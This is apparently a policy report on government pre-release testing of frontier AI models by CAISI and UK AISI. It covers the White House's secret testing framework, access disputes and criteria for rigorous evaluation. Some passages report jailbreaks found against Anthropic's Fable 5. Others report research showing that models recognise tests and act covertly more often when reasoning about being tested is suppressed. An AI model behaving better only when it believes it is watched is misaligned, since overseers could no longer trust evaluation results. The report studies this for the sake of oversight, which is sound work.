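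The argument doesn't work for open-weight models from American companies. A developer can add filters to a closed model after release or take it offline, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability. Some makers of open models worry instead that customers will prefer closed models because those seem to have government approval.

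### How much of the secrecy has a good reason

The administration has barely defended its decision in public. The order classifies the benchmarking process, but not the framework. When Axios raised this, the White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House declined to comment or did not respond when other reporters asked for its reasons.

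One can make a stronger case for secrecy from the order's purpose. The usual reasons for keeping test tasks private apply, and a company that knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it. Hostile states would learn from a list of covered models which ones are most worth stealing. Developers may also share more about their models if they trust officials to keep the information private.

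These arguments apply to the tasks, and to some extent to the threshold. They don't justify withholding what "state-of-the-art" means in the framework, which agencies take part or how a company becomes a trusted partner. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 keeps several sets of questions private but still gives scores for some of the most capable American hacking models of the time, describes each benchmark and states the budgets. The government evidently considered that level of detail safe to publish in July.

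Twenty-eight groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked the president on 9 September to release the framework. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may have to withhold some portions for security, but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warn that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies. As far as is known, the White House had not published the framework by early December.

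In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argues more broadly that the point of an evaluation is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If the public does not know the criteria or the results, people may suspect that officials approved a model as a favour to its developer or blocked one out of hostility. Londoño also asks whether a developer could still be liable for harm after a secret review had approved its model. He concludes that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none.

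Secret testing can still do some good, so that conclusion goes too far. CAISI's discovery of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent would have made the public safer even if OpenAI had never mentioned it. But Londoño is right that a secret review gives the public no grounds for confidence, because outsiders can't tell whether experts tested the model for a month or officials looked at the developer's own slides in a short meeting.

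Semafor reported industry concern that smaller companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. That would weaken the framework, which depends on developers choosing to join. Not knowing the terms also makes the framework look less voluntary to outsiders. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The order expressly rules out licensing, but the government had already restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and influenced the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer, so companies had reason to doubt how free their choice would be.

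### A proposal for outside assessors

Much of the criticism concerns what the public can see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) describes a different weakness, which would remain even if everyone involved had a security clearance. On its reading of the order, the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. If the standard is faulty, no qualified outsider could notice.

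The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-profit or university-run organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. The federation's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by MITRE. An assessor would act as an intermediary between the developer and the agencies, which would still make the final decision. The government already has a similar arrangement for approving the cloud services it uses.

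These centres are well suited to the technical part of the job because they have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. A second team could also catch mistakes that the original testers miss, such as the faulty prompts in UK AISI's July tests.

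The centres are less independent of the government than of the developers. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so under this plan the Pentagon would choose and pay the organisation that checks one of its own agencies. A centre that relies on defence contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is poor. Having Congress or a civilian agency choose the assessors would reduce this problem but would probably take longer to arrange.

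The federation accepts that an assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. That argument may hold for cost, but it is less convincing for time, since a review can last at most 30 days and may be much shorter. The centres could save time by checking the benchmark itself between reviews and only occasionally repeating the tests on a new model.

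The public would learn little from the plan unless the assessors could publish something. Even a one-page unclassified statement would help, if it confirmed how long the testers had, whether safeguards were off and whether the assessor agreed with the result. The federation also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions they perform. This would do more for openness, because companies could see whether they qualify and outsiders could object if the government favoured a firm that didn't.

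### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It concerns the companies' own controls and sets up no government testing. The president called its standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

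Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess the same controls. The team and the auditor will report to an independent committee of the company's board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording.

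Unlike CAISI or UK AISI, the auditor has to judge whether a company's controls work as intended, which it could do without measuring what a model can do. A company could pass its audit with a very dangerous model if its monitoring worked as designed. But an auditor who sees internal records over many months might notice failures that a short test before release would miss.

The accord lets the companies choose their auditors. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, noted that it establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, which the law firm Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The firm also points to new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, so a state may provide some outside check on the auditors.

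Two people in the auditing business have asked for stricter rules. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells AI assessments, says in *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Both would gain from rules that favour established firms, but they describe a real problem. A company that selects and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, and the accord does not define "independent".

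On 3 December officials met the six companies and announced dates for some of these steps, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will put its controls into practice. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

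The public may never see what the auditors find. Under the accord, their reports go to the board committee, and neither the accord's published text nor the December timetable mentions releasing them to the public or the government. A company could choose to publish its audit or summarise it in a system card.

The administration may still propose firmer rules. On 4 October the president announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI risks and on standards for advanced models. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter covers whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches and hacking incidents to the government. The task force will deliver its findings to the president and his chief of staff,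 and no commitment to publish them has been announced.

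## What release decisions and access disputes show

Outsiders can't read most government test results, but they can see when a developer delays a model, restricts it or takes it offline. If government testing influences these decisions, some of them should follow a finding by CAISI or UK AISI. But in the most dramatic case of 2026, a warning from another company reportedly prompted the decision.

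### Disputes before 2026

Doubts about UK AISI's access arose soon after it was founded. In April 2024 Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not let the institute test their newest models before release, while Google DeepMind had allowed some access. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to do. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, objected to companies having to satisfy each country separately. Anthropic gave UK AISI a model to test before release about two months later, which suggests that it had hesitated more for practical reasons than on principle.

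In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking international safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing details of its safety testing. Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI was among the model's testers. This reply only partly answered the complaint, which was mainly about what Google had published and when.

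### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The disputes in 2024 and 2025 were about what companies chose to share, but in June 2026 the US government intervened directly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received an export control directive to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

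The letter gave no details of the security concern. On PBS NewsHour, Sy and Hudgins reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic understood that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, all of which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

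Anthropic had an interest in playing down the method, and the government has not published its own account. But Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told PBS that many security experts who had seen the report also thought the government had overreacted.

Both governments had tested Fable by then. Anthropic wrote that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. It did not say how many hours each spent or which US agency took part. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before release.

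The CAISI test that Transformer reported may have taken place shortly before or shortly after launch. If it took place after launch, the American testers in Anthropic's account may have come from another agency, or CAISI may have tested the model twice.

There is little evidence that CAISI's findings influenced the decision. Its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and after the suspension he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer attributed the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. The Treasury secretary and the chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Fall's meetings may have helped settle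 the technical questions, but nobody has said what CAISI found or whether it changed anyone's mind.

Before the launch, UK AISI had already found a jailbreak that worked for single hacking questions. That result looks at least as serious as Amazon's, and the launch went ahead. Anthropic also wrote that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with UK AISI's failure to get the model reliably through a long attack. If Anthropic described Amazon's method accurately, the difference between launch and suspension was that a flaw had reached the president's advisers through a powerful executive, not that someone had discovered a much worse flaw.

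Anthropic restored access only after weeks of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Neither the company nor the government is known to have published test results that justified the restoration. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the suspension and the June executive order as signs of a wider shift towards national security officials deciding who may use advanced models.

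### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* relies on an unnamed source, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the limited release in a staff memo that The Information obtained. Altman wrote that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI also said publicly that it would limit new models to trusted partners in response to government requests. There is therefore good evidence that the government made some request, but not for its exact terms.

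This case offers better evidence that testing can affect a release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, a source told Axios. The source attributed the intervention to the model's "Mythos-like" ability. The White House had also been able to preview the model's capabilities.

But the delay for testing does not show that officials acted on the results. They could have insisted on the delay whatever the tests found, and no result is known to have changed its length. Lutnick's reported condition did not single out CAISI, and Transformer judged that the centre was only peripherally involved in the decisions to delay and then approve the model.

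In July, CNBC cited two unnamed sources in reporting that the government would also have to approve the lists of companies with early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable hacking models. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases and described participation as voluntary. As The Next Web pointed out, that description is hard to reconcile with what happened in June. It is accurate only in the sense that no law requires a developer to obtain approval.

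### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times first reported this, citing unnamed sources, and ITPro described it as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded that UK AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

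Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, then wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He also stressed that UK AISI has long-standing testing arrangements with major developers. Mint quoted another passage, in which he wrote that these relationships let the institute test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". This may imply that missing a smaller upgrade matters less, but a tester can't be sure how large an upgrade is before testing it.

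The Business and Trade Committee also had trouble getting access to UK AISI, whose evidence it needed to finish an inquiry. On 7 September it complained that the institute had finally offered a meeting date, but during the party conference recess, when the committee's members would be away.

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos 5.1 because the model was available only to a set of American organisations. This describes the restriction but doesn't explain it. eWeek noted that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, yet UK AISI had been allowed to test it.

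The July incident with Mythos 5 is another possible reason. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards, and UK AISI suspended its own riskiest ones until October. But UK AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra in August, and it could have studied Mythos 5.1's behaviour without giving the model open internet access. The incident may have made Anthropic more cautious, but neither organisation has said it was the reason.

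In late September Politico reported a different explanation. It said the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. An unnamed senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

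An unnamed British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and Business Standard carried the story. OpenAI declined to comment. In its public statement, the British government stressed close cooperation with the United States but did not confirm or deny the request. Officials on both sides supported the story, but none agreed to be named.

It is less certain that the request explains the Mythos 5.1 case. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed it, but the model came out three weeks before the report, and the date of the request is unknown. The claim that the policy applied to every new model also needs qualifying, because UK AISI had tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release. Those tests are consistent with a rule that American testers go first, but not with a rule that British testers must wait until a model is public. Letting American testers go first could still effectively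 bar British testing before release if the American review lasted until launch day.

### The reversal and the November models

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Straits Times, notes that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

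Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the outcome the next day. He said in a speech that Britain had worked with the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He said a recent summit with King Charles had made the breakthrough possible, while the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

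Neither government is known to have published the terms. The United States may have given up its claim to test first, or it may only have promised to finish quickly enough for UK AISI to test afterwards. The second arrangement could leave testers much less time.

UK AISI lost the chance to influence the launch of Mythos 5.1, but it had some form of access to the model by 23 October, when it published results from 300 runs.

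Pre-release access resumed in November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after UK AISI, METR and another outside organisation, Frontier Design, had tested the model underlying both (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, lists a section on UK AISI's testing in its contents, which the card for the 5.1 models had lacked.

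OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI says that UK AISI tested a pre-release version. As usual, OpenAI did not say how much earlier that version was.

UK AISI published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a new cyber range that simulates a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. It succeeded in every completed run, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats: UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending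 the network, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than intended.

De Zoete said UK AISI had expected the range to last much longer. Even so, OpenAI released the model. It says the public version has stricter protections against risky hacking requests and customers need extra vetting for wider access. These measures may be a response to UK AISI's results, or OpenAI may have planned them anyway.

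The effect on the British government is easier to see. The prime minister received the findings before publication, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to review their risk assessments urgently. Early testing can therefore help a government that has no say over a release by giving officials time to warn people who run vulnerable networks.

### How much of this is on the record

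The table separates claims that a named person or organisation has made from those that depend on unnamed sources.

| Claim | Named source | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | A US official |
| Amazon's warning prompted the directive | None | Press accounts |
| Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, in general terms | Source who spoke to Axios |
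| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | De Zoete | Financial Times sources |
| White House asked for US testing first | None | US and British officials |
| White House dropped the request | Narayan, on the outcome only | Not clear |
| UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release | OpenAI | None needed |

The events are mostly well documented, but the motives behind them are not. This makes it hard to judge whether testing matters, because outsiders would need to know why officials acted and whether they had read the test results.

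### Fragile access or rare exceptions

One can read the autumn dispute as proof that voluntary access is fragile. An informal request from one White House office, with no new law or public explanation, was apparently enough to threaten arrangements that UK AISI had spent almost three years building. The institute missed one of the year's most capable hacking models. Narayan has called Britain's position "very tenuous" and would not promise that the October arrangement would last.

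The opposing view is that Mythos 5.1 was an exception in a relationship that otherwise worked. From June to November, UK AISI tested at least five Anthropic and OpenAI releases in advance: Fable 5 with Mythos 5, Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra. It probably also tested GPT-5.6 in advance, since OpenAI's system card credits it with finding vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.1 is the only release that UK AISI is confirmed not to have tested in advance. It is unclear whether the institute had access to the three models of 22 September before their launch. Access resumed within ten weeks of the Mythos 5.1 launch, and Anthropic included the institute again in its next major release.

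The record supports the second view of how the companies behave and the first view of what their cooperation depends on. Anthropic and OpenAI seem willing to let UK AISI test most of their important models, and they have reasons to, including free expert help in finding flaws. But their willingness is not enough when the US government objects, which is most likely for the models with the strongest hacking abilities. UK AISI could therefore test most models and still miss some of those where testing matters most.

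A British law compelling access could help when a company is reluctant, as in the disputes of 2024, but an American export control order could forbid the company from obeying it. Reliable British access to models made in the United States therefore depends at least as much on an agreement between the two governments as on a British law.

### The missing powers and the bills on CAISI

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can block a release or compel a developer to hand over a model. The Commerce Department's use of export controls in June did not give CAISI either power. The department holds the export control authority and uses it to restrict who may use a model, so officials can act without asking CAISI for a test or explaining what a developer must fix. Anthropic argued in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a transparent process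 grounded in technical facts.

Several bills would establish CAISI in law. It now exists by executive decision, so an administration could abolish or reshape it without Congress.

| Proposal | Last known step | Funding for CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Introduced 26 February 2026 | Not stated |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Approved by the Science Committee on 25 June 2026 | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 |
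| Great American AI Act (House) | Discussion draft of June 2026 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 |

The House bill has advanced furthest. The committee approved it unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but postponed the debate over funding. Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, called the bill's $20 million "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million and lifting a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, but withdrew both proposals. Transformer reported that a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. That amount is double CAISI's 2026 appropriation but less than the $27 million the White House requested for 2027. The bill would only authorise the money, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

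Four senators from both parties introduced the Senate bill, which would establish CAISI in law and have it develop voluntary standards and tests (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*). A Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it went no further. The Great American AI Act is much broader and would also stop states from regulating how companies develop advanced models (FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Transformer judged that this provision left the act almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

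The administration supports putting CAISI into law but may not want testing to be its main job. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that standards were "the focus that they should have" (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). With that focus, CAISI could become permanent and still test fewer models.

As described publicly, none of the three proposals would let CAISI demand an unreleased model or stop a launch. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the House bill would let CAISI continue roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". The bill also orders a study of whether CAISI needs more authority and whether it should leave NIST. The broader draft goes somewhat further. CAISI would license private auditors, and leading developers would have to hire one, but they would not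 have to follow the auditor's advice. None of the three is known to have become law by early December 2026.

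## How far outsiders can judge the rigour of the testing

Both governments have begun to publish guidance on how to evaluate models well. In January 2026 CAISI published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, based partly on its work with American developers, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the US and the UK, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide mostly covers question-and-answer tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and tests of how a model tends to behave, which make up most of what UK AISI publishes about named models.

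A fuller standard has to come from research on outside evaluation and auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is that independent experts should use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims, and should examine the whole company as well as its models. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that do or promote this kind of assessment, so they have an interest in demand for it. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI claims to audit companies, so it is fairer to judge only the rigour of their model tests. The research on evaluation and auditing suggests seven criteria for doing so.

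### What a rigorous test needs

The tested checkpoint should match the released one. If a developer keeps training a model after the test, a clean result may come from a weaker or safer model than the one customers get. Even an unchanged model can become riskier if the developer loosens a filter, adds a tool or rewrites the model's standing instructions, and the old test result may no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues call this problem "configuration drift".

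Testers also need deep enough access. With black-box access, the weakest kind, they can only send prompts and read the outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an audit needs more. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, with fewer risks than deeper access.

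*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. With black-box access, testers can only prompt the model, even if its safeguards have been reduced. Grey-box access might also let them see the probabilities the model assigns to words or train it further on their own data. White-box access gives them all of the model's internal workings. Shallow access mostly leads to false reassurance, because testers can try only a tiny part of what users might type and a model may refuse to do something it is able to do.

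The third criterion is enough time and elicitation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that testers often get much less. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, testers can usually run existing tests and find obvious faults, but they rarely have time to design new tests, build software around the model or repeat runs that went wrong. A model may then look weak only because the testers were rushed. Testers can also overstate what a model can do if they tune their prompts too closely to particular tasks.

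Giving testers more time can make it harder to test the version that is released, since a developer may change a model a good deal in the 20 business days before launch. One solution is for testers to spend weeks on an early checkpoint and then repeat a small set of tests on the final one.

A test needs enough tasks, and they have to be valid, meaning that they measure the ability that matters. If hacking puzzles don't represent real attacks well, scores on them could overstate or understate the danger. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

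Chance differences between models look real when a test has too few tasks or attempts, as with the ten attempts on each cyber range. Even 100 questions may not be enough. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

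Test results should also hold when a model can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked them which was which. Two of the researchers work at UK AISI. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model scored highest in each of the three families of closed models. The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores don't show how often a model would consider, unprompted, whether it was being tested.

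Separate evidence indicates that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made it act covertly more often, and inserting reasoning about being tested made it do so less often. If testers ignore this effect, they may credit a model with good behaviour that it shows only in tests. The effect also weakens one argument for black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) described the results of such access as guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice, which is hard to maintain for a model that recognises tests.

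The tester has to be independent of the developer, or it may avoid awkward questions or soften its findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They would let a company correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. Government testers face a milder version of the problem. Developers don't pay them, but can stop giving them models.

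Finally, the findings should be able to affect a decision. France's evaluation institute advises testers to identify first which decision their work will inform and which results would change it, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A careful test can make a launch look well supervised even if the results arrive too late or nobody has to consider them.

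### How the two bodies compare

The table shows how much an outsider can learn about each criterion. "Shown" means public documents let readers judge whether the tests met the criterion, even if the answer is no. "Stated, not checkable" means officials, testers or developers have made a relevant claim that outsiders can't verify. The marks cover pre-release testing since the start of 2025 and reflect the best-documented cases.

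| Criterion | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| The tested checkpoint matches the released one | Undisclosed | Stated, not checkable |
| Access is deep enough | Stated, not checkable | Shown |
| Time and elicitation suffice | Undisclosed | Stated, not checkable |
| Tasks are valid and numerous enough | Undisclosed | Shown |
| Results hold despite evaluation awareness | Undisclosed | Shown |
| The tester is independent of the developer | Undisclosed | Stated, not checkable |
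| Findings affect the decision | Stated, not checkable | Stated, not checkable |

CAISI's reports on Chinese models describe its benchmarks in detail and include scores for American models, but CAISI has not said whether it uses the same tasks before an American model's release. Its mark for tasks is low for that reason. The table leaves out the joint reports of 2024, which would have earned CAISI "shown" for tasks. Its low marks are therefore evidence that it publishes less than it did in 2024, but they don't show that its testing got worse.

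UK AISI's mark for access is generous, because it depends on a few of Anthropic's system cards. In those cases the institute and Anthropic both describe the access in enough detail to place it on the scale that Charnock and colleagues propose. UK AISI had the models' full written reasoning and some word probabilities, which puts its access at the lower end of grey-box. It has also written that it often can't train the models further. Nothing comparable is public for models from Google, xAI or Meta.

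European regulators may get considerably more access. Draft EU rules, on which the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) commented, would cover access to a model's weights, the systems that host it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Those rules would rest on legal powers, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI has.

The mark for UK AISI's tasks applies only to its work on hacking and sabotage, where it describes the tasks, reports the number of attempts and acknowledges weaknesses, such as the lack of active defenders in its cyber ranges. For biology and chemistry, it gives the number of questions and the scores of human experts but doesn't name the models tested, so a separate mark for those subjects would be "stated, not checkable".

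Time and elicitation was the hardest criterion to mark for UK AISI. The institute publishes token budgets for many cyber tests, but the only clear figure for how long it had access to a model is for Sonnet 4.5. That figure came from Anthropic's system card and was far below the EU's 20 days. For later models, the public information is limited to phrases such as "compressed testing window". Readers also don't know how many people worked on each test, so the length of access alone wouldn't tell them how much testing was done.

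UK AISI's "shown" for evaluation awareness means the public record shows that its behavioural tests do not yet meet the criterion. UK AISI has measured the problem and warned readers not to treat good behaviour in its tests as typical. This disclosure is still useful, because readers can't tell from CAISI's few statements about its pre-release testing whether CAISI has checked for the problem.

Outsiders cannot easily judge either body's independence because the testing agreements are secret. UK AISI's unflattering findings about Anthropic's models suggest independence, but readers would never see a finding that the institute had agreed to drop.

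Outsiders have no recent CAISI reports on American models to examine. Critics also fear that government officials could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, according to an Associated Press report carried by América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

On the last criterion, developers say that findings from both bodies led to fixes. These claims are plausible, but most concern repairs to safeguards. No published document shows that a finding by either body delayed or stopped a launch.

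### What "no serious weakness" could mean

A developer's system card might say that a government body "tested the model and found no serious weakness" because every attempt to get past the model's safeguards failed. That statement could describe anything from a quick check to one of the most thorough tests ever carried out.

The number of attempts limits how much this result can show. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is approximately

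p = 3/n.

By the rule of three, if every attempt in a test fails, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about three divided by the number of attempts. That bound is about 15% after 20 failed attempts and about 0.15% after 2,000. The true rate may be far lower or even zero.

An attacker who tries 20 times has a 96% chance of getting through at least once if the success rate is 15%, but only a 3% chance if it is 0.15%. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who can automate 1,000 attempts has a 78% chance, so 2,000 test attempts without a success can't rule out success by someone persistent. A developer that bans accounts after a few suspicious requests would reduce this risk, so readers also need to know what protections surround the model.

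The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what a real attacker would try. If testers send 2,000 harmful questions using one jailbreak from the internet, they learn a lot about that jailbreak but very little about others. How long testers have access to the model affects which attacks they can try.

In two days, a team can run thousands of short automated attempts with known methods, but it has little time to study how the safeguards work or invent a new attack. If UK AISI had stopped testing Fable 5 after two days, it might have reported only the jailbreak for single questions and missed the one that sometimes worked over several steps.

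Six weeks is about 30 working days, 50% more than the EU code specifies. In that time, a team could develop new attacks, fix faults in its own tests and check the final version. If it made only 20 attempts, the statistical bound would still be 15%. But 20 attacks that experts designed for the model could reveal more about what a skilled attacker could do than 2,000 automated ones. The result would be strongest if testers made 2,000 varied attempts over six weeks, and weakest if they made 20 in two days.

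For long tasks, time also limits the number of attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy cyber range took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At those rates, 2,000 runs would take 30,800 hours of running time and cost about $336,000. A team could finish them in six weeks by running about 31 at once, but would have to run more than 650 at once to finish in two days. Making large numbers of attempts is therefore realistic when testing whether a model refuses harmful questions, but much less realistic when testing long attacks.

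Even if readers knew the number of days and attempts, they wouldn't know what the testers counted as "serious" or who wrote the imaginary sentence. The sentence also doesn't quantify uncertainty or limit its claims to what was tested, both of which CAISI's draft guidance recommends, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

### The case for secrecy

Testers have good reasons not to publish everything, since a full account of a successful jailbreak would show others how to repeat it, and a biology test may contain details that would help someone make a weapon. ISED advises evaluators to give such findings to developers and trusted government bodies but keep them out of public reports.

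Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words. Testers who work with several companies might carry knowledge from one to another, even by accident. Developers who fear leaks may give testers shallower access, so some confidentiality can make a test more rigorous.

Publication can also spoil a test, because later models may learn the answers. This concern applies to DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISI. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the questions had to be new to the models and stay private. Scale did disclose that experts wrote the 600 questions and that the best models answered about 67% correctly.

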